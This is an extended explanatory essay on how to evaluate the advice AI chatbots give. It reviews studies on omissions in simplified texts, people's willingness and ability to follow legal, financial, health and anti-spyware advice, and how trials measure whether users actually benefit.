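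One way to look for omissions is to compare the two texts claim by claim. Guidroz and colleagues had a model split each original into separate claims and look for each one in the simplified version. They deducted 2 points for a missing claim and 4 for a claim that had become false. They chose these weights by judgement, and the weights don't take a claim's purpose into account. If a chatbot simplified advice about spyware and left out the warning to speak to a domestic violence advocate before removing the spyware, it would lose 2 points, the same as for leaving out who makes the spyware.

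Stephan and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times. They compared the 50 results with a checklist of each document's medical content and found nothing missing. This is reassuring for documents the model only has to reword, although independent medical experts did not check every version in detail.

Questions for readers can also test for omissions if they are based on the original text. Guidroz and colleagues wrote their questions without seeing the simplified texts, so they could not tailor them to what Gemini had kept. Questions about advice should cover its warnings and exceptions, because these make a general instruction safe for a particular person.

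An expert can then try to answer the same questions using only the simplified text. If the expert can't find an answer, the simplification has removed it. If the expert can but ordinary readers can't, the wording or the order needs work. In the spyware example, questions based only on the simplified text might cover how to find and delete the app. A reader could answer them all correctly and still not know that deleting it might provoke an attack.

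## Whether people are willing to follow the advice

Someone who understands advice can still decide not to follow it. Psychologists have studied such decisions for decades, mainly in health, and their theories suggest what researchers should ask besides "Would you follow this?"

### Five beliefs about a stolen password

Protection motivation theory, which R. W. Rogers developed in the 1970s, describes how people respond to a danger. They judge how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge whether the recommended step would work, whether they could do it, and how much time, effort or money it would take. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to the advice to change a password that had leaked in a data breach. The thoughts in the table are invented examples.

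| Belief | In favour of changing the password | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "I use the same one for my bank" | "It's only a recipe site" |
| Likelihood | "Thieves try stolen passwords automatically" | "Nobody would bother with me" |
| Effectiveness | "The old password will stop working" | "They already have my data" |
| Confidence | "I know where the setting is" | "I can't even remember the login" |
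| Cost | "It takes two minutes" | "I'd have to update four devices" |

*A review of health behaviour theories* reports that an earlier version of the theory multiplies beliefs about severity, likelihood and effectiveness, while the most recent version adds them and counts drawbacks against them. If the beliefs multiply, someone who is frightened but thinks a new password is pointless has no motivation to act, and a scarier warning won't change that, though it might if the beliefs add.

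In the summer of 2022, Zou and colleagues told 1,386 people about data breaches that had affected them and recommended changing the password. Some people also saw a message about the possible consequences, some saw instructions for making the change, and some saw both. The message about consequences made people 1.48 times more likely to say they intended to change the password. Seeing both made people 1.54 times more likely to report that they had changed it. The three groups shown extra messages did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that two messages work better than one.

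These effects were small, and people's general attitude to security and the time since the breach were also associated with what they did. Some people had forgotten the password or found they had no account on the site. Zou and colleagues point out that leaving a password alone can be reasonable if someone has protected themselves another way, so inaction doesn't always mean the advice was unpersuasive.

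The theory leaves out some influences, such as pressure to do what other people do. It also doesn't treat trust in the adviser as a separate factor. Zou and colleagues cite research on the Chrome browser's warnings about stolen passwords, in which some users wrongly assumed that Chrome could read their passwords. Someone who believes that may ignore a correct warning.

### People who are not ready to change

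Changing a password is a single task, but following advice about diet or exercise means forming a new habit. The transtheoretical model, another theory from health psychology, divides this kind of change into five stages: not seeing a problem, hesitating, preparing, acting and maintaining the change. A list of local gyms may help someone who is preparing, but someone who is hesitating may first need to think about why exercise would be worth the effort.

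*Large language models can't effectively recognize users' motivation*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, describes how Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin tested ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2 on 25 scenarios covering all five stages. The chatbots gave relevant information to people who had already set a goal, but they did not recognise when people were resistant or hesitant, or give them what they needed to move to the next stage. Chin attributes this to people at different stages phrasing their questions in much the same way. If so, a better model might still miss the difference unless it asked users about their motivation.

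The three chatbots are now obsolete, but the same research group has tried to fix the problem. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) instructed a small open model, Llama 3, to act as a counsellor and gave it examples of motivational interviewing, a method that uses open questions and reflection to help people resolve mixed feelings. They recruited 26 people who meant to improve their diet within six months but not within the next 30 days. Each person spent about ten minutes talking with the counsellor and ten with the ordinary model. Their intention to change immediately, rated from 0 to 10, rose after both conversations, but significantly more after the one with the counsellor.

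Participants did not significantly change their beliefs about the severity of the risk, their own vulnerability, the benefits of change or the barriers to it. Protection motivation theory treats similar beliefs as the source of motivation. Perhaps a supportive conversation strengthens intentions in some other way, or the study was too small to detect a change in beliefs. Participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the researchers watched the conversations on a shared screen.

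It is also unclear how much such conversations change behaviour. Interviews in *Bloom* (2025), a study of an AI coach for physical activity, suggest that the coach affected people's motivation and mindset more than their short-term behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train Chinese models to reply in line with the principles of motivational interviewing. That would be progress, but a reply can follow those principles without making the user less reluctant.

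### Lawyers against ChatGPT

Most research on willingness to follow AI advice asks people to rate the advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) did this with UK legal advice, using 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law based on posts to a Reddit forum. ChatGPT-4o and three lawyers each wrote short answers. Participants read nine answers from each source and rated their agreement, from 1 to 9, with the statement "I would feel confident acting on the advice provided."

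| Group | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers' advice. When the source was shown, there was no significant difference. People who knew the source were, on average, slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than people who didn't, so the label did not put them off. For the lawyers' advice, the increase was larger. But the evidence that labels changed the gap between ChatGPT and the lawyers is weak. The researchers estimated that the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if labels made a difference as if they made none.

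In a third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or a language model had written each answer. Using their ratings to pick the lawyer's answer from a pair containing one of each would succeed 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People in the first two experiments may therefore have had some idea who wrote each answer, but probably not much of one.

The experiments don't show why people preferred ChatGPT's advice. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but a readability formula scored them as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Another possibility is that ChatGPT more often told people what to do. In one example, a landlord had agreed to a dog and later threatened to evict the tenant over it. ChatGPT suggested negotiating and then contacting a housing charity. The lawyer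 only discussed whether a spoken agreement can change a lease, which gave the reader little to act on.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was correct, and in at least one case ChatGPT and the lawyer disagreed. A user was building a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height rules needs no permission, whatever its material or colour, except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right and no exception applied, a user who followed ChatGPT would have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

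### The same financial advice in three styles

A study of financial advice seems to contradict the legal results. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had GPT-5.3 Instant answer eight questions on topics such as credit card debt and travel insurance. They then rewrote each answer by hand, once in the style of a financial planner and once in that of an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. They showed 285 US adults four answers each, with a correct source label, an incorrect one or none.

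Participants rated the planner style above the AI style on every scale except how well the advice acknowledged risks, nine of ten in all. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations for readability and 0.23 for willingness to rely on the advice. Without labels, the planner style was still rated higher on eight scales, including willingness to rely on the advice.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers on what appears to be the same experiment, adds a side-by-side comparison. The planner style was the first choice of 47% of participants, the forum style of 29% and the AI style of 24%. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their choice, but people may not notice how much a label affects them. In the earlier ratings, an "expert" label had raised willingness to rely on advice by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with no label, almost as much as the planner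 style had.

It would be easy to conclude that people trust AI about law but not about money. The designs don't support that:

| | Legal advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the "expert" text | Practising or academic lawyers | Researchers, working from an AI draft |
| Content of the texts | Free to differ | Same facts and recommendation |
| AI text | ChatGPT-4o's short answers | GPT-5.3 Instant as a "neutral AI financial assistant" |
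| Preferred when source hidden | ChatGPT | Planner style |

The legal experiments compared ChatGPT's advice with single paragraphs written by three lawyers, though lawyers rarely give clients advice that short. The financial experiment tested whether the same recommendation is more persuasive in a professional voice, and no financial planner wrote any of the text. Both results could therefore hold in either field. People may like measured, well-organised advice that weighs the options, and a busy lawyer's paragraph may lack those qualities. The AI style in the financial study was also deliberately impersonal, so an ordinary chatbot might be more persuasive.

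The financial result shows that people's willingness to follow advice can change even when the advice stays the same. A developer could raise that willingness by having a chatbot write like a financial planner, without improving its recommendations.

### Imagining the next few months

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to assess more than first impressions. For each of 50 Reddit posts asking for help with self-discipline, it compared two highly rated human replies with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources. They ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by long-term benefit, "considering feasibility, motivation/adherence, and sustained benefits".

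Both models ranked above the top Reddit comments, and the gap widened when raters thought about the long run. Another 49 raters judged edited replies to 25 of the posts. They most often preferred a human comment that an AI had improved, but when asked about long-term benefit, they preferred GPT-4o's advice with AI edits. Length may also have affected their preferences, because AI editing increased the average human comment from 113 words to 317.

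Asking about motivation is better than asking which reply is best, but this question told raters to imagine that the person follows the advice consistently for several months, and then to consider whether the person would stick to it. Raters who took the first part literally had no reason to give a low rank to a plan that most people would abandon in a week. The question also combined willingness, ability and benefit in a single ranking, so a low rank doesn't show which was missing. The raters were also predicting other people's motivation. The people who wrote the posts already wanted to change, but none of them rated the replies.

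### Warnings lower trust in everything

If people are too willing to follow AI advice, a developer might warn them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the standard disclaimer quoted in the title or a series of cards describing particular risks, with examples. Some cards were about AI in general and others were about health. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations about health.

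The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and people became less willing to follow its advice. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. People's average confidence in deciding when to use AI did not differ significantly with the cards (3.85) and without them (3.97). Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. In terms of protection motivation theory, the cards described a threat without giving people a step they felt able to take.

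Higher confidence would not necessarily have been a good result. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought the least informed participants closer to the better informed ones, which may be an improvement, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone made better decisions. A person who becomes equally suspicious of all AI advice will reject some good advice as well as some bad.

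### Scoring acceptance and rejection

Willingness to act is useful only when the advice is good, so a test should include some wrong advice and record how people respond to it. None of the legal, financial or well-being studies did this. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of people who would follow right advice, and *b* the share who would follow wrong advice. If following right advice is worth *G* points and following wrong advice costs *L* points, the average result is

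value = p × a × G − (1 − p) × b × L

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's advice is right. If the advice is written in a persuasive style, 80% of people would follow it when it is right and 70% would follow it when it is wrong. If it is written in a plainer style that shows the reasoning, the figures are 70% and 30%. The persuasive style would score higher in a survey of willingness. It is also better overall, by 0.65 to 0.60, if following wrong advice does as much harm as following right advice does good, so that *G* and *L* are both 1. But if the harm is five times the benefit, the plainer style is better, by 0.48 to 0.37. The two styles are equal when the harm is 2.25 times the benefit.

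These numbers are invented, and showing the reasoning may not have that effect. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely on AI more without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Those explanations would have looked successful in an evaluation that measured only willingness to follow the advice.

A test that includes wrong advice should include errors that users can spot from their own circumstances. For example, someone whose abuser lives with them could see that securing the home Wi-Fi against outsiders won't help. Most people can't be expected to know that a VPN won't remove spyware, so a test built on errors like that would mainly measure technical knowledge. The test should also present the advice as hypothetical and correct the errors afterwards, so that no one leaves with a dangerous instruction.

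Users can also check advice before deciding, and Kapadia and colleagues recommend recording whether people accept, reject or verify it. For the user with the metal fence, calling a planning adviser would be a better response to ChatGPT's answer than following or ignoring it. But if a chatbot correctly tells a user to call an ambulance, stopping to check could be the worst response, so a test can't give the same credit for checking in every case.

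## Whether people are able to carry out the advice

Someone can understand and believe a piece of advice but be unable to follow it because they can't find the setting, can't pay the fee or live with the person they need protection from. Researchers usually study this by asking people how hard the advice would be to follow. This is quick, but people can misjudge what they could do, just as they can misjudge whether they understood a text.

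### 374 separate instructions

Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, tried to cover most of the security advice that an ordinary internet user might find. They asked 50 people what they would search for and collected the top Google results for 110 of those searches. They also added pages from websites that librarians, IT staff and security researchers recommended. This gave them 1,264 documents about online security, of which only 614 contained advice for ordinary users. Most of the others were advertisements, news reports or help pages with nothing to act on.

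Two researchers broke the advice into single instructions, such as "Use a password manager". After merging duplicates, they had 374 distinct instructions, which appeared 2,780 times in all. This can reveal one impossible step on an otherwise easy page. But it also removes the directions that came with the step, so a person rating "Encrypt your hard drive" had to imagine doing it without any help.

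Members of the US public rated each instruction from "not at all" to "very" on how confident they were that they could do it, and on how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be. These ratings can differ a lot for the same instruction. Turning off Bluetooth, for example, takes seconds but is disruptive for someone with wireless headphones. Separately, 41 security professionals judged whether each instruction would make a typical user safer, make no difference or do harm, and estimated how much it would reduce the risk.

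Most of the advice did reasonably well. Only 49 of the 374 instructions got the worst possible rating on at least one of the four questions. The advice to put smart-home devices on their own network got the worst rating on all four.

Advice about storing data was fairly easy to read, but people had little confidence that they could follow more than half of it. Documents about antivirus software were difficult to read, though people thought they could manage the steps. Editors who tested only comprehensibility would have revised the antivirus pages and left the storage advice as it was.

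All four ratings were related to whether people said they followed the advice. This is some evidence that the questions measure something real, although both the ratings and the data on following the advice are self-reported.

### Too much good advice

The bigger problem was the amount of advice. The experts considered 89% of the instructions effective and placed 118 of them among the "top 5" things they would recommend. Users put 146 among their top three. US government websites alone offered 205 different instructions, which would take 34 hours to follow at ten minutes each. Redmiles and colleagues call this a "crisis of advice prioritization".

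Each expert rated only about 38 instructions and never saw the whole list, which makes the figure of 118 a worse result. If the instructions were assigned at random, an expert with a firm top five would come across one of them only about half the time. All 41 experts together would then have picked about 21, but they picked at least five times as many.

The experts' risk estimates are also a poor basis for ranking the advice. Their median estimates were that using a browser's incognito mode reduces risk by 45% and encrypting a hard drive reduces it by 5%. Incognito mode mainly stops the browser from keeping a history on the device, so it is hard to see how it could reduce risk nine times as much as encryption. All the experts who rated the advice to keep a password until it is compromised called it harmful, although the US standards agency NIST had already stopped recommending routine password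 changes.

Redmiles and colleagues suggest that experts keep recommending every piece of security advice because hardly anyone has measured which steps prevent break-ins, so they can't show that any of it is useless. The researchers want advisers to measure the effects and cut the list to the few steps that matter most. In *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, Redmiles adds that people with the fewest resources suffer most from the lack of priorities.

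These documents date from 2017, but chatbots learned from pages like them and may well list everything too. Unlike a web page, though, a chatbot can find out about the user's situation and choose a first step to suit it.

### What experts and survivors thought of the same chatbots

Prakash and colleagues used the questions about confidence and difficulty in their study of technology-facilitated abuse. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots made for people in abusive relationships, Aimee and Ruth, which are built on GPT and Claude. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. The questions they put to the chatbots came from Reddit, Quora and published research with survivors, and they prompted the two general models to put the user's safety first.

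Two of the researchers acted as the experts. For each answer, they agreed on about three authoritative sources, then graded accuracy and completeness on three levels and marked the answer safe or unsafe. An answer could be unsafe because it left out a warning, such as that an abuser might react badly to losing access. The experts did not grade actionability because they believed that only people who had experienced such abuse could judge it.

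The experts found fault with 86% of the 268 answers, according to the paper's results section (its introduction says 81%). This standard is strict, because an accurate and safe answer still counted as flawed if it missed one important point. The safety results are more worrying. The experts rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest share of the four, and 74% of Aimee's, the highest. They graded 139 answers from GPT-4o but only 43 from each of the others, so Aimee's figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction.

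The researchers then recruited 114 survivors through Prolific, who each rated five answers, giving 570 ratings of 180 answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, Aimee scored best for both confidence (2.35) and difficulty (0.83, where lower is easier). Ruth scored worst, with 1.98 and 1.28. Aimee's lead over GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance, but survivors found Aimee at least as easy to follow as any other chatbot, even though it gave the most unsafe answers.

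Survivors also did not give higher ratings to the answers that the experts considered perfect. The comparison included only 22 of these answers, with three or four ratings each, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

The two sets of ratings can both be right, because an instruction can be easy to follow and still be dangerous. Leaving out a warning may even improve the ratings, since the answer is shorter and the task looks simpler. A developer who relied only on survivors' ratings might have chosen Aimee.

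Relying on the experts alone would instead make answers very long. The experts recorded 49 cases where an answer should have mentioned that spyware can survive a factory reset, and another 47 where it should have suggested using a banking app to check whether someone had removed the phone's built-in protections. In 50 cases the answer failed to suggest that the user stop using the compromised device or account, and in 46 it failed to suggest keeping it as evidence. Each of these points may be right for somebody, but an answer that included them all would also have to explain when to stop using a phone and when to keep it as evidence.

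### What stood in survivors' way

Survivors could also explain their ratings. Their comments were about more than actionability:

| Concern | Times raised | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| Technical challenges | 92 | Actionability |
| Fear that the abuse would escalate | 72 | Actionability |
| Overwhelming answer | 71 | Comprehensibility |
| Doubt that the solution would work | 54 | Willingness to act |
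| Money | 43 | Actionability |
| Time | 42 | Actionability |
| Hard to understand or follow | 36 | Comprehensibility |
| Practical arrangements | 26 | Actionability |

The comments were optional, so the counts reflect what came to mind and don't measure how many people face each barrier. Many comments were positive, including 87 from people who felt confident about following the answer. Survivors also rated answers to other people's questions, and nobody had to act on the advice.

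Ruth's answers received 41 of the 71 complaints about being overwhelmed. One answer was 692 words long, and all of Ruth's answers began with the same standard introduction. This probably explains much of Ruth's low rating, and a developer could fix it without changing the advice.

Other barriers are harder to remove because they occur together. GPT-4o advised one user, whose ex owned the family phone plan, to get their own plan. A survivor who rated this answer wrote that doing so would be difficult "when my spouse is paying the bills" and could start an argument about why they wanted one. A free phone plan would solve the payment problem but not prevent the argument. The advice would earn a point on the PEMAT checklist for naming a clear action, and the checklist would not capture either problem.

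Fear and stress can also make otherwise simple steps hard to carry out. Sixty-eight participants raised emotional concerns, and one wrote that the strain "could affect my ability to think clearly". Someone in that state may make mistakes when given ten instructions, even if they could follow one.

Survivors often disagreed about the same answer. That is to be expected if one has a separate income and another does not, and it means an average rating can hide a group of people who cannot follow the advice.

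The four chatbots are now out of date, and Prakash and colleagues did not test any reasoning models. But most models in the more recent *HelpBench* test also failed to warn that removing spyware could lead to violence, so the problem continued after GPT-4o.

### What a legal step requires

Following legal advice usually takes several steps, and a sound claim can fail at any of them. A person has to know which jurisdiction's law applies, act before the deadline, complete the right forms, pay the fee or get it waived, and send everything to the right court.

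*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. The paper rejects both an answer that states a deadline as if it applied everywhere and one that refuses to give legal advice. It prefers an answer that offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs, but asks where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord before giving a deadline. Asking about the notice may reveal that the tenant only mentioned the problem in the hallway, in which case the first step is probably to send a dated letter.

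Chatbots often fail to ask such questions. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal advice into scripted conversations and tested 23 chatbots with them. About 58% of the replies gave advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave more of it. Four lawyers then reviewed ten conversations each.

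The immigration lawyer warned that the documents some chatbots listed were not enough for a complete application. Even if a user followed every instruction correctly, the authorities might reject the application, or accept it and later deny it. In the foreclosure cases, users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, and chatbots including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested measures such as filing for bankruptcy. The lawyer would first have asked about the owner's finances and what a delay would achieve, such as time to sell the house for a better price.

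One reviewer criticised Claude Fable 5 for giving very specific steps that led users to act alone, which the reviewer thought "would rarely be successful". The clear directions may have made a difficult procedure look manageable, although clear directions usually make advice better.

Lawyers have a professional interest in this question, and the test was hard on the chatbots in some ways. The cases all came from disputes over bad or unauthorised help, and the scripted user moved on to the next request even if the chatbot had asked a question. Still, Escher and colleagues identified a real weakness, because a chatbot that doesn't ask for the facts will get them only if a real user happens to volunteer them.

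The chatbots suggested outside legal help in 81% of replies, but this figure is harder to interpret because the researchers counted private lawyers and legal aid organisations together. "Consult a lawyer" is accurate advice that many people can't afford to follow. The name of a free local service that takes eviction cases would be much more useful.

### People who use chatbots for their own disputes

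In the UK, the law reform charity JUSTICE surveyed people about legal problems in the previous two years. Its report, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, found that 233 of the 1,428 people with a recent dispute had used a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of those 233 had relied on the chatbot alone, and the group used an average of 3.7 sources of help. Other people may therefore have filled some of the gaps in the chatbots' advice, and testing a chatbot by itself would not measure that help.

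Some users wanted help taking action more than they wanted advice on what to do. One person had to deal with a bailiff over council tax on a property they had left months earlier, and asked for "a script for me to say on the phone".

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. In 77% of the posts, the AI had drafted a letter or other document. Several people wrote that a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one landlord waived a fee within minutes.

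A letter to a landlord is one of the easier legal steps to complete because it needs no court, official form or filing fee. This might be why good outcomes were most common in posts about housing, at 44% of 34 posts. People reported good outcomes in 26% of posts where their opponent had a lawyer and 50% where the opponent had none, though the second group contained just 18 posts. Overall, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to one, probably more because of which stories people post than because of how well the advice works.

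One user nearly failed to deliver legal papers to a defendant because the chatbot had invented a court address. Checking an address takes a minute, but only 17% of the posts mentioned any independent check of what the AI had written. Owens and colleagues point out that other users may have checked without mentioning it.

### Filing a case is only one step

The largest body of evidence comes from US federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* describes a second study, by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, with a similar finding. That study also found more motions, which are formal requests to the judge, in each case.

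AI may not be the only cause of the rise in filings by people without lawyers. A critic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* notes that consumer debt has also been rising, and that these filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, before chatbots could have helped with them.

Cohen-Sasson also looked at the complaints themselves, which are the documents that open a lawsuit. The analysis covered civil rights cases and one other large category, and flagged complaints whose style resembled AI writing. The method is imperfect because some people write that way unaided. Among complaints written without a standard court form, the results were:

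| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Finished cases that were dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Finished cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Judgments won by the plaintiff | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, since the flagged group had only 47 clear judgments. The difference in dismissals probably isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show that AI made anyone's complaint worse. AI may have allowed people with weaker cases to file when they would otherwise have given up. The flagged plaintiffs were also more likely to be filing for the first time in the sample (79% compared with 70%), so inexperience may account for part of the gap.

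Whether these people were able to carry out the advice depends on whether an evaluation counts filing a complaint as success or also requires that the case not be dismissed. All of them filed a complaint, but more than half of those whose cases had finished had them dismissed.

Fees are a separate barrier. Federal plaintiffs who say they can't afford the filing fee can ask to file without paying it in advance. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with such a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the average number of filings per quarter, these figures imply that the number of cases with a waiver grew by roughly 30% and the number without one by roughly 70%. If chatbots contributed to the increase, they seem to have helped mainly people who could already afford the fee.

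Software may eventually take over more of the procedure. *LegalWebAgent* (2025) tested AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf, with tasks such as finding free legal services in Montreal and completing an online application about a landlord-tenant problem. An agent like this could find and fill in the form, but the tenant would still need the facts, the fee and a day off work for the hearing.

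None of these studies tracked each step people attempted after getting a chatbot's advice. JUSTICE plans interviews to begin finding out whether users act on what chatbots tell them. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research in the UK, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose legal matters went through them.

### Turning a list into a first step

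Suppose someone writes that their spouse is good with computers and seems to be reading everything on their phone. A chatbot might reply with the following list. It is invented, but most of the items are typical of the advice that Prakash and colleagues collected:

- Change the passwords on all your accounts.
- Turn on two-factor authentication.
- Scan the phone for spyware.
- Back up your data and reset the phone.
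- Secure your home Wi-Fi.
- Install a VPN.
- Search the house with a radio-frequency detector.
- Switch to an encrypted messaging app.
- Get a phone plan in your own name.
- Keep a record of what has happened.
- Contact the police, a lawyer or a domestic violence organisation.

The list takes days to complete and puts one of the most important items last. A VPN and secure Wi-Fi won't stop a spouse who lives in the house and may have put spyware on the phone. Encrypted messages don't help if the spouse can unlock the phone. The experts considered radio-frequency detectors largely ineffective. Resetting the phone could destroy evidence and would alert the spouse that the user had found out.

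A better reply might be:

> If you are in danger now, call emergency services. Otherwise, don't change any passwords or remove anything from your phone yet, because your spouse may notice and react badly. First, call a domestic violence helpline from a phone your spouse can't check, such as a friend's. Ask them to help you plan what to do about your own phone. Until then, use your phone as you normally would, but keep anything private off it, including this chat.

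This advice requires one phone call, which takes no technical skill and little or no money. The safety condition comes before the step it applies to, so a reader who stops halfway will still have seen the warning. Unlike the list, the advice also allows for the possibility that the user is reading the answer on the phone the spouse is monitoring.

The short reply leaves out backups, evidence and account security, so an expert grading completeness would mark it down. The helpline may not be able to help with these either, because earlier research found that advocates struggle with technical abuse, and Prakash and colleagues knew of only three specialist clinics in the United States. The chatbot would therefore need to offer the technical steps later, once the user has a safety plan and a device that the spouse can't see.

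Some users would also find the reply excessive, such as someone who shares a phone password with a nosy but harmless spouse. The chatbot could ask about the relationship, although people don't always recognise the danger they are in. Prakash and colleagues suspect that warnings tied to the user's own question would work better than a standard introduction, but they have not tested this with survivors. A simple test would be to show survivors the list and the short reply, and ask what they would do first and what might stop them.

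## Whether following the advice leaves people better off

Someone may follow a chatbot's advice about a rash and find a week later that the rash has gone. That doesn't show that the advice worked, because many rashes clear up by themselves. To measure user benefit, researchers need to know how people get on without the advice as well as with it:

user benefit = average outcome with the advice − average outcome in a comparison group

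The two groups in a randomised trial should be alike on average at the start, so a clear difference between them at the end probably comes from the advice. Some kinds of user may still gain more than others, and the average would not show this.

### Better than what?

Suppose a chatbot advises people who have lost access to their email, and 60% of them get back in within a week. With invented figures, the benefit depends heavily on what the comparison group does:

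| Comparison group | Back in within a week | Chatbot's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 35% | +25 points |
| Searches the web | 52% | +8 points |
| Calls a technician | 68% | −8 points |

Comparing the chatbot with doing nothing shows whether its advice has any effect, and comparing it with a technician shows whether it could replace one. How much it benefits users depends on what they would have done without it. If half would have done nothing, 40% would have searched the web and 10% would have called a technician, about 45% would have got back in without the chatbot, so its benefit is 15 points. The Oxford trial came close to this comparison by letting its control group use any source they normally would.

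*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot with a written questionnaire and with a control group. Two weeks later, people who had used the chatbot felt more accountable for their goals than the control group did, by 0.29 standard deviations. The difference between the chatbot and questionnaire groups was only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. Without the questionnaire group, readers would have attributed the benefit to the AI, when a form worked nearly as well.

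Few trials compare a chatbot with another person. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes one from the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, nearly 300 new students either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with an AI companion, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became measurably less lonely. The AI companion did no better than the journal, so a trial comparing only those two would not have shown that texting a student helped.

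Asking another person for help can also have benefits unrelated to the answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Some participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A trial that measured only whether the task got done would miss any such benefits.

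Sometimes the advice also affects the comparison group. If a doctor learns to explain more because some patients bring questions from a chatbot, the other patients benefit too, and the gap between the groups shrinks. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) accounts for this by including a second comparison group. It randomly assigned patients of 117 physicians to have chatbot access or not, giving 5,838 visits with access and 5,828 without. The second comparison group consisted of 6,010 visits to another 62 physicians, none of whose patients had access.

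### Being offered advice and following it

Many people who receive advice don't follow it, so the effect of offering advice differs from the effect of following it. Suppose researchers randomly offer advice to 500 of 1,000 people with a similar problem, and 200 of those 500 follow it. The invented table shows how many people in each group solve the problem:

| | Would follow the advice | Would not follow it | Everyone |
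|---|---|---|---|
| Offered advice | 140 of 200 (70%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 230 of 500 (46%) |
| Not offered advice | 110 of 200 (55%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Offering the advice raises the success rate by 6 percentage points overall and by 15 points among people who would follow it. In the top row, 70% of followers succeeded and 30% of the others did, so a researcher who looked only at that row might attribute a 40-point gain to the advice. But 25 of those points arise because the people who follow advice in this example would have done better anyway.

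In a real trial, nobody knows which members of the comparison group would have followed the advice, so researchers can't fill in the first two cells of the bottom row. They can still work out the 15 points:

effect of following = effect of the offer ÷ (share who follow when offered − share who follow anyway)

Here that is 6 ÷ (0.4 − 0) = 15. The formula assumes that the offer makes no difference to people who don't follow the advice. That would be false if, for example, a frightening answer kept them awake at night.

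A health service deciding whether to provide a chatbot needs the 6-point figure, because it can't make people follow the advice. The 15-point figure matters more to someone who is determined to follow it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) built part of this distinction into an experiment in which 3,793 adults in the UK and US worked through scenarios that tempt people into common errors of judgement. One group saw no AI advice, a second had to click to see it, and a third saw it automatically. The second group shows the effect of offering advice, and the third shows the effect of receiving it.

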